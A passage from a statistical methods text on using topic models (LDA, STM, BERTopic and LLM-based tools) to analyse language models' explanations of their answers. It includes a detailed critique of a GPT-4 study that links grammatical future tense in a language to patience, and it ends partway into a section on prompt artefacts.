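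The number of topics determines how finely the model divides the texts. Steyvers and Griffiths report that too few topics generally produce very broad ones, while too many produce odd combinations of words that nobody can interpret. In the tokens study, a single topic covers every kind of risk. More topics might have separated the risk that tokens lose value from the risk that nobody pays, and these two risks would call for different experiments with people.

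Statistical methods can suggest a number. The researcher can fit the model to some of the texts and see how well it predicts the words in the rest. One common measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_d$ stands for the words of a text that the model has not seen. A perplexity of 200 means that the model is as uncertain about each word as if it had to choose among 200 equally likely ones, so lower is better. However, the number with the lowest perplexity need not give the most useful topics. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, compared models with about 10, 25 and 50 topics and could not establish which number people found clearest. They advise choosing by the purpose of the study, with few topics for an overview and more for a narrow theme.

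The sampler can settle on different solutions depending on its random starting point. Steyvers and Griffiths ran LDA twice on 37,651 educational texts, with 100 topics each time. Most topics in one run had a close match in the other. In the worst-matched pair, both topics were about money, but one had "gold", "poor" and "silver" near the top, and the other had "pay", "bank" and "income". Topic numbers are also arbitrary, so topic 3 in one run may be topic 1 in the next. Researchers therefore can't average topic 3 across runs, and they have to match topics by their words before comparing runs.

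An analyst can deal with both problems by fitting the model several times with different starting points and numbers of topics. A theme is worth pursuing if it appears in nearly all of the fits, but probably not if it appears only with four topics and one starting point.

Topics are labelled last, and it is easy to overlook that the labels are chosen, because they look like part of the output. "Risk and uncertainty" is an interpretation of 20 stems. Someone else might have called the topic "falling value", because the stems include "valu", "chang" and "decreas". The label affects the design of the next experiment, since an experiment on risk would vary the chance of payment, while one on falling value would vary inflation.

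### Checking what a topic means

The most probable words in a topic are often common in other topics too. Pew Research Center's *An intro to topic models for text analysis* suggests also ranking words by how distinctive they are, as the table above does crudely. Roberts and colleagues recommend words that are both frequent in a topic and exclusive to it. They also examine representative texts, those with the largest share of the topic. This is probably the most useful check for model explanations, because reading the twenty texts highest in "urgent needs" would take only a few minutes and would show whether GPT-4 was claiming such needs or denying them.

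*Reading Tea Leaves*, by Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, introduced a more formal check called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked people to pick the odd one out. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If a topic has no clear theme, people can only guess. In one topic from newspaper articles, the model had grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", and 87.5% of the participants picked "taxis" instead of the added word.

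Chang and colleagues also tested the shares, in a task called topic intrusion. People saw the title and opening of an article along with four topics, three with large shares in the article and one with a small share, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. A topic whose words fit together can pass the word test but fail this one if the model gives it large shares in the wrong texts.

Both tests showed that statistical fit doesn't guarantee meaning. Chang and colleagues compared three topic models on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, a variant of LDA in which topics can be related, generally predicted unseen articles best, yet people found its topics the hardest to make sense of. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with less interpretable topics. (The correlated model may have been at a disadvantage, because an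 intruding word could come from a closely related topic.)

A topic model can improve its predictions by capturing any regularity in the words, including habits of phrasing unrelated to themes. This is a particular risk with text from language models, which often repeat phrases such as "it depends on". A topic that collects these phrases will fit the data well but won't help identify the reasons behind the answers.

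Because tests with people are expensive, researchers often use automatic coherence scores instead. A common one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(x,y)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance. If two words each occur in 10% of the texts and occur together in 5%, their NPMI is about 0.54. A topic's score is the average NPMI over pairs of its top words.

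These scores can be misleading. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found that automatic coherence scores favoured some topic models over others when people's judgements did not. Prouteau and colleagues found a sharper conflict when ten philosophy students made nearly 4,000 judgements about topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Top2Vec had the highest coherence of the six methods but did worst at word intrusion, with students finding the intruder 69% of the time. They found it 90% of the time for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence.

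Prouteau and colleagues added a test that could be used to check Goli and Singh's merger. People see eight words and say whether they come from one topic or two. If they couldn't tell a mixture of topics 2 and 4 from a single topic, merging the two would be reasonable. The test is hard, though, and the students agreed much less on it than on word intrusion (a kappa of 0.27 against 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

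Language models can't yet replace people in these checks. *ProxAnn* (2025) describes mixed correlations between language models' and people's answers on intrusion and rating tasks, with ordinary coherence scores sometimes doing better. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated topics on a three-point scale and missed differences in how people interpreted them. Newer models may well do better, but a language model may still rate a topic from another model's explanations as clear because both models use the same phrases.

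### Structural topic models

LDA gives every text the same prior, whether the wait was one month or three years. In the structural topic model (STM) of Roberts and colleagues, the prior depends on the text's recorded features $X_d$, such as the wait, the interest rate and the language. The shares come from

$$\eta_d \sim \mathrm{Normal}(X_d\gamma,\ \Sigma), \qquad \theta_{dk} = \frac{e^{\eta_{dk}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_{dj}}}$$

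The coefficients $\gamma$ describe how each feature raises or lowers each topic's share, and $\Sigma$ describes how the shares vary together. In LDA, the shares are nearly independent, except that they must sum to one. An STM can represent a tendency for texts about risk to also mention investment.

Suppose there are two topics, risk and needs, and $\eta$ is fixed at 0 for needs and has a mean of $-1 + 0.05 \times (\text{months of waiting})$ for risk. At that mean, the risk share is 28% for a wait of one month and 69% for a wait of 36 months. The share for a particular explanation can differ from these values because it also depends on the explanation's words.

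The words within a topic can depend on recorded features as well. An STM starts from the overall log frequency of each word, $m$, and adds a deviation for each topic:

$$\phi_k \propto \exp(m + \kappa_k)$$

How often a word appears within a topic can also vary with features of the text. Roberts and colleagues give the example of Democrats and Republicans, who may both discuss taxation but use the word "estate" at different rates. In the tokens study, the topic model could allow "chip" to appear more often in the risk topic for explanations translated from some languages, without treating those explanations as a separate theme.

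Roberts and colleagues fit the model with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each text's topic shares, with the topics held fixed, and updating the topics and coefficients given those shares. As with LDA, different starting points can lead to different solutions. Researchers can carry the uncertainty about each text's shares into later regressions that use those shares.

In studies of model explanations, the features are the conditions that the researcher set. When the prior includes them, the topic model pulls the topic shares of a short or vague text towards the average for its condition, which makes texts within a condition look more alike than they are. Fitting the model again without the conditions shows how much the topics depend on them. This second model is a correlated topic model, the kind that people found hardest to interpret in the study by Chang and colleagues,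 so its topics need especially careful checking.

### BERTopic

LDA and STM treat "low pay" and "low wage" as unrelated except for the word "low", unless the texts themselves show that the words belong together. BERTopic avoids this by grouping texts according to their overall meaning. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, describe its usual steps:

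1. Embedding: a pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, 384 of them by default, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. UMAP, a method for reducing the number of dimensions, compresses these lists while trying to keep similar texts close together.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, looks for regions where many texts lie close together. It decides how many clusters there are and leaves out texts that don't clearly belong to any.
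4. A word-scoring formula picks out the words that are typical of each cluster.

The formula treats all the texts in a cluster as one long text. The score of a word $t$ in a cluster $c$ is

$$W_{t,c} = f_{t,c}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{A}{f_t}\right)$$

where $f_{t,c}$ is the word's frequency in the cluster, $f_t$ is its frequency in all clusters together, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. If clusters average 10,000 words, a word that occurs 20,000 times overall has its frequency multiplied by about 0.4, and one that occurs 200 times has it multiplied by about 3.9. Words like "option" thus lose out to words like "urgent". They affect only the description, however. The clusters come from the embeddings of the full texts, which still contain all the repeated phrases.

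BERTopic assigns each text a single topic, so it measures how many texts belong to a topic, not how much of each text is about it. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* used it to compare language models by the proportion of their travel explanations in each topic. Assigning only one topic loses information when an explanation gives several reasons. If an explanation discusses both urgent needs and investment, BERTopic assigns it to one of them or leaves it out.

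Splitting each explanation into sentences before embedding would help, because the share of its sentences in each cluster can then serve as a topic share. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, dividing stories told by 1,100 people into statements with one idea each. Their results also point to a weakness of embeddings, because "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a similarity of about 0.75 out of a maximum of 1, although they describe opposite situations. "I need the money now" and "I don't need the money now" may likewise end up in the same cluster.

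Jiang and colleagues compared STM and BERTopic on 14,238 replies from American childcare providers to a question about their family's biggest challenges. The replies averaged 15.6 words, and about a third had five words or fewer. Across 144 runs with different settings, BERTopic produced more coherent topics. Its average NPMI was 0.09 with the standard embedding, against −0.08 for STM. Correcting spelling changed neither figure, and stemming raised STM's only to −0.07. A larger, 1,536-dimension embedding lowered BERTopic's score to 0.07.

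BERTopic's topics were also more stable. When Jiang and colleagues corrected the spelling and refitted the models with 30 topics, 18 of BERTopic's topics kept all five of their top words. None of STM's did, and most kept only one or two. However, BERTopic left between 27% and 41% of the replies without a topic, depending on the settings. STM kept every reply but dropped 42% to 48% of the words because they were very rare or very common.

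Attaching the survey question to each reply before embedding it gave the biggest improvement, raising BERTopic's coherence to 0.12. This makes sense for a one-word reply such as "Income", which means little without the question. Attaching the question is unlikely to help with model explanations, which usually repeat it already, and could make them even harder to tell apart.

Coherence scores can differ from human judgments, so these figures alone aren't enough to decide which method is better. But Jiang and colleagues also read the topics and found that BERTopic separated themes more clearly, while STM often mixed several in one topic. The word-intrusion results from Prouteau and colleagues also favour BERTopic. STM might have done better with its "spectral" starting method, which the comparison left out.

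### Topics proposed by language models

A third kind of tool uses a language model to read the texts and name the topics. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these. TopicGPT prompts a model to propose topics from the texts, merges similar proposals and then has the model assign topics to all the texts. LLooM has a model extract key sentences, clusters them and has the model summarize each cluster as a topic. The user gets a name and a description for each topic, such as "Trade: focuses on the exchange of goods", instead of a list of words. Users no longer need to remove stopwords or stem words, and they can prompt the model for distinctions that a bag of words loses, such as whether the writer claims or denies an urgent need.

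Li and colleagues compared both tools with LDA and with their own system, BASS, in which a person approves or rewrites topics that a language model suggests. They used summaries of American bills and 2,000 invented science-fiction plots, both with known categories. The table shows how well the topics matched those categories on two measures, each of which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated grouping.

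| | LDA | TopicGPT | LLooM | BASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills: adjusted Rand index | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Bills: normalized mutual information | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Bills: number of topics | 65 | 73 | 44 | 46 |
| Science fiction: adjusted Rand index | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Science fiction: normalized mutual information | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Science fiction: number of topics | 65 | 4 | 269 | 53 |

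They also had 120 people answer questions about the texts before and after using one of the tools. People generally gave better answers afterwards, and automatic scores showed little difference between the tools. Human judges comparing pairs of answers preferred those from BASS users for both collections. For the bills, they preferred answers from users of any tool with a language model over those from LDA users. For the science fiction, TopicGPT had no such advantage over LDA, because it had produced only one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics.

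TopicGPT may have done so much better on the bills partly because GPT-4 had already learned about legislation in training. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the topics of both collections without showing it any texts. Over 95% of its guesses for the bills were among the true categories, but none of its guesses for the science fiction were.

Explanations of choices about money are more like the bills. Economists explain impatience by risk, opportunity cost and urgent needs, and any recent language model could propose those three topics without reading a single explanation. A researcher should therefore collect the model's guesses first and compare them with the topics it proposes after reading the texts. Topics that appear only after reading are more likely to come from the texts. Someone should also read examples of each topic, because in Li and colleagues' study TopicGPT proposed an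 agriculture topic for a collection of mathematics problems.

These tools have improved along with the models behind them. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026), a study of software packages, cites a human evaluation in which such methods beat BERTopic on short texts. It also warns that topics may be random artefacts unless the researcher checks that they are robust. A simple check is to run the tool again with the texts in a different order or with another model.

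### Which method suits model explanations

None of these comparisons used language models' explanations, which differ from survey replies in ways that affect the choice of method. Model explanations have complete sentences and few spelling mistakes, so BERTopic's advantage with very short replies matters less. Each usually gives several reasons, which favours methods that allow a mixture of topics in each text. Explanations of answers to the same question also use very similar phrases, so the differences of interest lie in relatively few words, and any method may produce topics that reflect the phrasing instead.

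An STM is probably the best choice for measuring how much of the text each topic takes up, since it allows several topics per text and uses the conditions the researcher set. LDA is a reasonable substitute if $\alpha$ is small enough for short texts. BERTopic, applied to single sentences, is better for finding themes, especially when the same reason appears in different words. A theme that appears in both an STM and a sentence-level BERTopic is less likely to come from the assumptions of either method.

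None of the three reliably separates "I need the money now" from "I don't need the money now", and that difference is essential for a study of motives. Once the themes are known, the researcher can have a language model code each explanation for whether it mentions a theme and whether the theme counts for or against waiting. People should code a few hundred of the same texts by hand, without seeing the model's codes or the conditions, to measure how often the model is wrong.

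## Relating topics to differences in answers

Goli and Singh compared the topic shares across waits, interest rates and languages. As the wait grew, risk and uncertainty took up more of GPT-4's explanations and investment and opportunity cost took up less, while the share for urgent needs hardly changed. As the interest rate rose, investment and opportunity cost also took up less, but urgent needs took up more and the share for risk stayed flat.

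Both patterns would make sense in a person, because more can go wrong in three years than in a month, and few investments can beat an offer of 200% a year. Goli and Singh suggest that the increased discussion of risk could help explain why people's discount rates differ between short and long waits.

For the languages, they ran a regression for each topic:

$$Y_k = \alpha S_k + \eta_{d_k i_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

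$Y_k$ is the topic's share in text $k$, divided by its average share in all the texts. $S_k$ is 1 if the language has strong future-time reference and 0 if not. $\eta$ is a separate constant (a fixed effect) for each of the 63 combinations of wait and interest rate, so the regression only compares answers to the same question. An $\alpha$ of −0.2 means the topic's share is lower in strong-reference languages by 20% of its average.

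| Topic | $\alpha$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and uncertainty | −0.209 | 0.025 |
| Investment and opportunity cost | +0.138 | 0.015 |
| Urgent and immediate needs | −0.083 | 0.021 |

The risk topic differs most between the two groups. Goli and Singh conclude that the difference in patience "might primarily be due to differences in risk and uncertainty aversion", and note that earlier studies found the amount of risk companies and banks take also differs between the two kinds of language. But they don't discuss several problems with this conclusion that follow from their design and published figures.

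Language type explains very little of what GPT-4 wrote. The published figures imply that it accounts for about 0.8% of the variation in the risk share, 1.1% for opportunity cost and 0.3% for urgent needs. Small differences can still be real, but these could easily have other explanations.

### Shares that must sum to one

Suppose an explanation has 100 words, with 40 about opportunity cost, 40 about urgent needs and 20 about risk. If the model adds 40 words about risk, the share about opportunity cost drops from 0.40 to 0.29, even though the text still has 40 words about it. A chart of the shares would wrongly suggest that the model now gives less weight to opportunity cost.

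In this example, the share for urgent needs also drops from 0.40 to 0.29. When only one topic grows, all the others shrink by the same percentage, which gives a rough test of the published patterns. As the wait grew, the share for opportunity cost fell but the share for urgent needs didn't. More talk of risk can't have caused that alone, so GPT-4 must also have written less about opportunity cost or more about urgent needs. Similarly, added text about urgent needs can't fully explain the pattern for the interest rate, because the share for risk would have fallen too.

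The language results also pass the test, though less clearly. The coefficients imply that the average share in strong-reference languages was 19% lower for risk, 8% lower for urgent needs and 15% higher for opportunity cost than in weak-reference languages. Growth in opportunity cost alone would have reduced the shares of risk and urgent needs by the same percentage, so it does not explain why risk fell by about 12% relative to urgent needs. It may, however, account for part of risk's 19% drop.

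The three coefficients also amount to only two findings. Because the shares sum to one, any gain for one topic must equal the losses of the others:

$$\sum_j \bar\theta_j\,\alpha_j = 0$$

where $\bar\theta_j$ is the average share of topic $j$. Anyone who knows the average shares and two of the coefficients can work out the third.

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by reporting the number of words on each topic, which is the topic's share times the length of the text. They can also compare two topics using the log of the ratio of their shares, $\log(\theta_{\text{risk}}/\theta_{\text{needs}})$, which stays the same when a third topic grows.

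The problem gets worse when the shares are treated as causes instead of outcomes. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that there is no straightforward way to change one topic's share while holding the others constant. A researcher can, however, add or remove a single reason, so coding each reason as present or absent is better suited to causal questions. Conjoint studies usually treat the attributes of an option the same way.

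### How many independent observations there are

The regression has 13,860 texts, but language type varies only between the 22 languages. If GPT-4 happens to write a lot about risk in Thai, perhaps because of how it translated the question, all 630 Thai texts will share that tendency. Collecting more Thai texts would give a more precise estimate of the tendency but no further evidence about strong-reference languages in general.

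Clustered standard errors allow for such similarities between texts in the same group. Goli and Singh clustered by cell, which gives 1,386 groups of ten texts. Each cell is one combination of language, wait and interest rate. Clustering this way treats the 63 Thai cells as independent. Since the comparison is between types of language, the errors should be clustered by language.

The published figures allow an estimate of how much this could matter. If $m$ texts in each group resemble one another with a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

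$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If all texts were independent, the standard error for the risk topic would be about 0.020. The published standard error is 0.025, which implies a correlation of about 0.07 between texts in the same cell. In the worst case, that correlation comes entirely from the language and holds between all 630 texts in that language. The standard error would then be 0.020 × √(1 + 629 × 0.07), or about 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.09 for opportunity cost and 0.14 for urgent needs.

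With these larger errors, none of the three differences would reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. The correct standard errors lie between the published ones and these upper limits. If half of the similarity came from the language, the risk difference would be just over two standard errors from zero, so it may be real, but it is much less certain than it would be with the published error.

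The 22 languages aren't fully independent either. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are close relatives and all have weak future-time reference, as do Malay and Indonesian. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish are also related, and all have strong future-time reference. The same difficulty affects research on people. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* examines whether the link between grammar and saving remains after accounting for the shared cultural history of languages.

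A simple check that needs no new data is to average the texts for each language, then repeatedly assign the "weak" label to ten of the 22 languages at random and recompute the difference. If random labels often produce a difference as large as the real one, grammar probably isn't the reason. Shuffling the labels of whole language families would be stricter.

### Why less talk of risk might go with less patience

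Even if the risk difference is real, its direction is hard to explain. GPT-4 was less patient in strong-reference languages, but it also wrote less about risk in them. If it chose the early payment because of the risk in the later one, it should have written more about risk in the languages where it was less patient.

This may be because many texts in the risk topic deny that there is much risk, because the stray "chip" translations distort the topic, or because risk has little to do with the difference in patience.

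Opportunity cost is a better candidate than risk on these figures. Being able to invest the tokens is a reason to take them early, and GPT-4 wrote more about this in the languages where it was less patient. It wrote less about this at high interest rates, where it chose to wait more often. Both patterns are consistent with opportunity cost pushing GPT-4 towards the early payment. They don't show that it did, but they make the focus on risk look premature.

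Research with people suggests another possible explanation. In *Language and economic behaviour*, Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that words like "will" express certainty more than distance in time. Having to use them could make future events seem less risky, which would fit GPT-4's lower share of risk talk in strong-reference languages. But it should also make speakers more patient, and GPT-4 was less patient in those languages.

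### From topics to answers

A topic can explain a difference in answers only if it varies with the condition and also affects the answer. Goli and Singh report only the first link. They had the topic shares and the final choice for each of the 13,860 texts, but they don't report whether texts with more talk of risk more often ended in a choice of the early payment.

A regression could test this:

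$$\log\frac{P(\text{later}_k)}{P(\text{sooner}_k)} = b\,M_k + \eta_{d_k i_k} + \lambda_{\ell_k}$$

Here $M_k$ measures how prevalent the topic is in text $k$, for example by the logarithm of the ratio of its proportion to another topic's. The constants $\eta$ and $\lambda$ account for the overall effects of the question and the language. If $b$ is close to zero, GPT-4's choices don't depend on the topic in any way this regression can detect, and the topic is a poor explanation for the differences between conditions.

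Mediation analysis combines the two links. A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. In the simplest version, with a condition $X$, a mediator $M$ and an answer $Y$, the researcher fits

$$M = aX + e_1, \qquad Y = bM + \tau X + e_2$$

(leaving out the constants). The product $ab$ is the mediated or indirect effect, and $\tau$ is the direct effect, which includes everything that doesn't pass through $M$. Their sum is the total effect of $X$ on $Y$.

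Suppose lengthening the wait raises the risk share by 10 percentage points, and each 10-point rise in the risk share lowers the chance of waiting by 3 points. The mediated effect is then −3 points. If the chance of waiting falls by 12 points overall, talk of risk mediates a quarter of the fall.

Robertson and colleagues used this method with 113 English and 122 Dutch speakers to test whether grammar affects patience through the way people talk. Participants completed sentences about the future, and a program counted how often they used the future tense. They then made 84 choices between a smaller sum now and £10 or €10 later. The English speakers used the future tense in 59% of their sentences and the Dutch speakers in 33%, a difference of 1.36 standard deviations ($a$). Among the English speakers, an increase of one standard deviation in future-tense use went with a fall of 0.64 ($b$) in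 the logarithm of $k$, which measures how steeply a person discounts the future.

The mediated effect is 1.36 × (−0.64), or −0.87, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to −0.28. On this estimate, English speakers' use of the future tense made them more patient, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts.

A second study, with 606 people, shows that the product can't be inferred from the overall difference between groups. Its coefficients imply a mediated effect of about −0.5, but the direct effect was +1.10. The English speakers were less patient than the Dutch overall, although the effect through the future tense was in the opposite direction. The risk topic could likewise differ between language groups without contributing to the gap in patience, or could even make it smaller.

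The simple product works for linear models. A choice between two options needs a more general definition:

$$\text{mediated effect} = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]$$

The first term is the average answer the model would give under condition 0 if it wrote about the topics typical of condition 1. The second is the average answer under condition 0 with the topics the model normally writes about there. The first average cannot be observed in ordinary data, so the estimate depends on assumptions.

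### What mediation analysis assumes

The main assumption, sequential ignorability, has two parts. In the tokens study, it requires that nothing else affects both the condition and the resulting topic or choice, and that nothing unmeasured affects both the topic and the choice. The first part is easy to satisfy because the researcher sets the wait and the interest rate, but the second is harder because GPT-4 generates the topics itself. If GPT-4 is already likely to choose the early payment before it starts writing, that tendency can produce both an explanation full of risks and the choice. The regression would then attribute the choice to the talk of risk.

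*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, had the same problem with text length. In one task, the treatment lowered document quality scores by 4.96 points, and a mediation analysis attributed 1.61 of those points to word count. The 95% interval for the mediated share ran from 18% to 53%. The paper warns that the estimate assumes no unmeasured factor affects both length and quality, which may not be true. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that this assumption is false.

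Both links must also come from the same runs. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge affordable-housing proposals either an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a short explanation, or the explanation first and then the choice. Asking for the explanation first changed both the topics and the choices. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often when it explained first than when it chose first.

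| | Qwen 2.5 14B | Phi-4 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that differed from choice-only, explanation second | 3.6% | 20.6% | 1.4% |
| Choices that differed from choice-only, explanation first | 20.6% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

Some of these differences are sampling noise, since each run was sampled afresh at a temperature of 0.7. Phi's choices changed in a fifth of cases even when the explanation came second, so putting the explanation first seems to have added only about nine percentage points. For the other two models, the order clearly mattered. Cai and colleagues therefore say that their study doesn't estimate whether the content of explanations mediates direct choices. The same limit applies to the tokens study.

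### A study with both links

Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, looked at both links in simulated surveys about inflation. They had GPT-4.1 answer as 200 people drawn from a real American survey, at 51 simulated dates between 1990 and 2023. The model explained each forecast before giving a number. The researchers read a sample of the explanations, had a language model suggest themes independently, and settled on five categories of reasons. A GPT-based classifier then assigned each explanation to every category that applied.

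The reasons varied strongly with inflation. In mid-2018, when inflation was low, 90% of the explanations treated it as normal. In late 2022, none did. That year, 68% expected inflation to return to normal, and 54% mentioned personal experience of prices, up from 30%. One explanation can give several reasons, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%, and this coding avoids the sum-to-one problem.

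For the second link, Wu and colleagues compared the reasons with how much the simulated people changed their forecasts after learning the past inflation rate. The changes were smaller at dates when more explanations mentioned personal experience, with a correlation of 0.45 on a measure that rises as the changes shrink. Wu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on their own experience of prices when inflation is high, so they pay less attention to new information.

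However, inflation could produce this correlation without any help from personal experience. It had a correlation of 0.75 with mentions of personal experience and 0.61 with the weakness of the response. The correlation that remains after accounting for inflation is

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.75 \times 0.61}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.61^2)}} \approx -0.01$$

The correlation shrinks from −0.49 to about −0.16 for explanations that treat inflation as normal, and from 0.32 to about 0.13 for those that expect a return to normal. With 51 dates, neither remaining correlation is clearly different from zero. Two strong correlations with the same condition are not enough to establish mediation, but these figures don't disprove the proposed mechanism either, because averages by date hide differences between individual explanations.

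### Topic shares are estimates

Each topic share is estimated from the words of one explanation, and most explanations are short, so the shares contain random error. This error mostly makes the results less precise when the share is the outcome, as in the regressions on language type, but it also biases them when the share is used to predict the answer.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, work out the bias for a simple case. If $\theta$ is the true share, $N$ is the number of words and $b$ is the true effect, the estimated effect approaches

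$$b \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + E[1/N]\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]}$$

Suppose a topic takes up 25% of the text on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each explanation has 40 usable words. The fraction is then about 0.69, so the regression would underestimate the effect by almost a third. With 200 words per explanation, it would underestimate the effect by only 8%. The underestimate is probably larger in practice, because this calculation assumes that the researcher knows which topic each word belongs to.

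In a mediation analysis, this error makes the second link look weaker than it is. The estimated mediated effect is then too small, and the difference is counted as part of the direct effect.

Collecting more texts doesn't remove the bias. Battaglia and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. Ziyu Jiang (2026), in *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates*, finds that the problem remains even when the researcher knows the topics exactly, because a short text has too few words to estimate its topic shares precisely. Longer explanations would help, but asking for them may change what the model writes about.

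The two main remedies are to estimate the bias and subtract it, or to fit the topics and the regression together as one model, so that uncertainty about the shares carries over into the estimated effect. Battaglia and colleagues tested both and found that they performed well. Jiang's method estimates the effect from how words occur with one another and with the outcome, without estimating each text's topic shares.

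A common way to estimate how topic shares vary with the condition is to draw many plausible sets of shares from the fitted topic model, run the regression on each set and combine the results. *A Bayesian approach to modeling topic-metadata relationships* (2021) argues that the usual version of this method mixes two statistical frameworks without a sound theoretical basis. It proposes a Bayesian beta regression, which is designed for proportions and can show how much individual texts vary around the average.

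None of these corrections helps if the topics are hard to interpret. In an experiment on formal and informal writing, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) fitted LDA with two to ten topics and identified the topics that the treatment made more common. The typical words in those topics didn't correspond clearly to formality or any other feature of style. A researcher can therefore detect that a condition changes the topics without knowing what it changed in the text.

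### When the answers come from different models

Researchers can use the same approach to compare language models that answer the same questions, with the model as the condition instead of the language or the wait.

*Beyond Accuracy* asked 15 models 90 questions from four statistics exams, from high school to doctoral level. Each model answered every question and explained its answer, which produced 1,350 texts. The researchers fitted a structural topic model with 20 topics and let each topic's share of a text depend on the model, the exam, the type of question and whether the question included an image. They fitted a second version to the 1,095 multiple-choice explanations, adding as a factor whether the answer was right, wrong, inconclusive or missing.

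The models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.0 to 78% for Grok 4.3, but their topic profiles were almost identical. The researchers also found no evidence that the topics differed between right and wrong answers. They conclude that the models use the same statistical concepts but differ in how reliably they apply them.

This conclusion may be right, but the topics were unlikely to show anything else. Most of them are subjects such as histograms, hypothesis tests and confidence intervals. Every model answered the same 90 questions, and a question about a histogram leads to an explanation about histograms, whether or not it is correct. A wrong explanation can also differ from a right one by only the word "not".

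The topic the researchers named "Reasoning with Incomplete Information" should have revealed a difference, because the models differed widely in how often they declined to settle on an answer. GPT-5 did so on 19% of the multiple-choice questions and Grok 4.3 never did. If even a difference this large didn't produce a detectable link between topics and outcomes, the analysis may not be sensitive enough to find subtler ones. Comparing explanations of the same question would be a better test because it removes the differences between subjects, but the topic model included only the exam and not the individual question.

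The researchers did find that models from the same developer worded their explanations more similarly. On a scale from 0 (no shared vocabulary) to 1 (identical word use), explanations from two models by the same developer averaged 0.510, and those from different developers averaged 0.481. The gap is small but consistent, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.037.

*Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* found larger differences between models. It tested how well 11 small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, could predict people's choice of transport from their circumstances and the available options. The researchers used BERTopic to group the models' explanations for one Swiss survey, then merged the resulting topics into four: time and cost, income and travel class, convenience and transfers, and leftover prompt text and formatting errors.

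| | Time and cost | Income and class | Convenience | Errors and leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99–100% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 96% | – | – | 4% |
| Stealth 1.2 7B | 89% | – | – | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 6% | 2% | 24% |

(A dash marks small or unreported shares.)

The researchers link a strong focus on time and cost to more accurate predictions. Gemma 3 12B was the most accurate model when it saw examples of similar travellers, and Llama 3.2 1B was among the weaker ones. But much of the difference in the table comes from broken output. Without the errors and leftovers, time and cost make up 89% of Llama's explanations and about 99% of Stealth's. A model that often produces broken text is also likely to predict badly, regardless of how it weighs travel time.

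The ranking isn't consistent either. Without examples, the DeepSeek model had a slightly lower share for time and cost than Gemma but predicted better, scoring 0.542 against 0.497 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The study compares whole models and doesn't test whether a given model predicts better on the trips where it writes about time and cost. That comparison would hold the model's general ability constant.

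Changes to the prompt can also create a misleading link between explanations and accuracy. When the prompt included examples of other travellers' choices, the models' explanations mentioned fewer of five common factors, such as comfort and frequency, and their predictions generally improved. The examples could have caused both changes, but someone who saw only the explanations and scores might conclude that considering fewer factors leads to better predictions.

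The prompt may explain why time and cost dominated, because in half of the runs it included an instruction to weigh factors "such as time, cost, and purpose" before choosing.

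## When topics reflect the prompt

A model's explanations can contain a theme just because it was in the prompt. If the question is about months and options, the explanations will mention months and options, and a topic model may return them as a topic that looks like a finding. A prompt artefact is a pattern in the output that comes from the prompt's wording, format or translation rather than the subject under study. Researchers can find some artefacts by comparing the topics with the prompt word by word, but others consist of words that aren't in the prompt.

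### Words copied from the question

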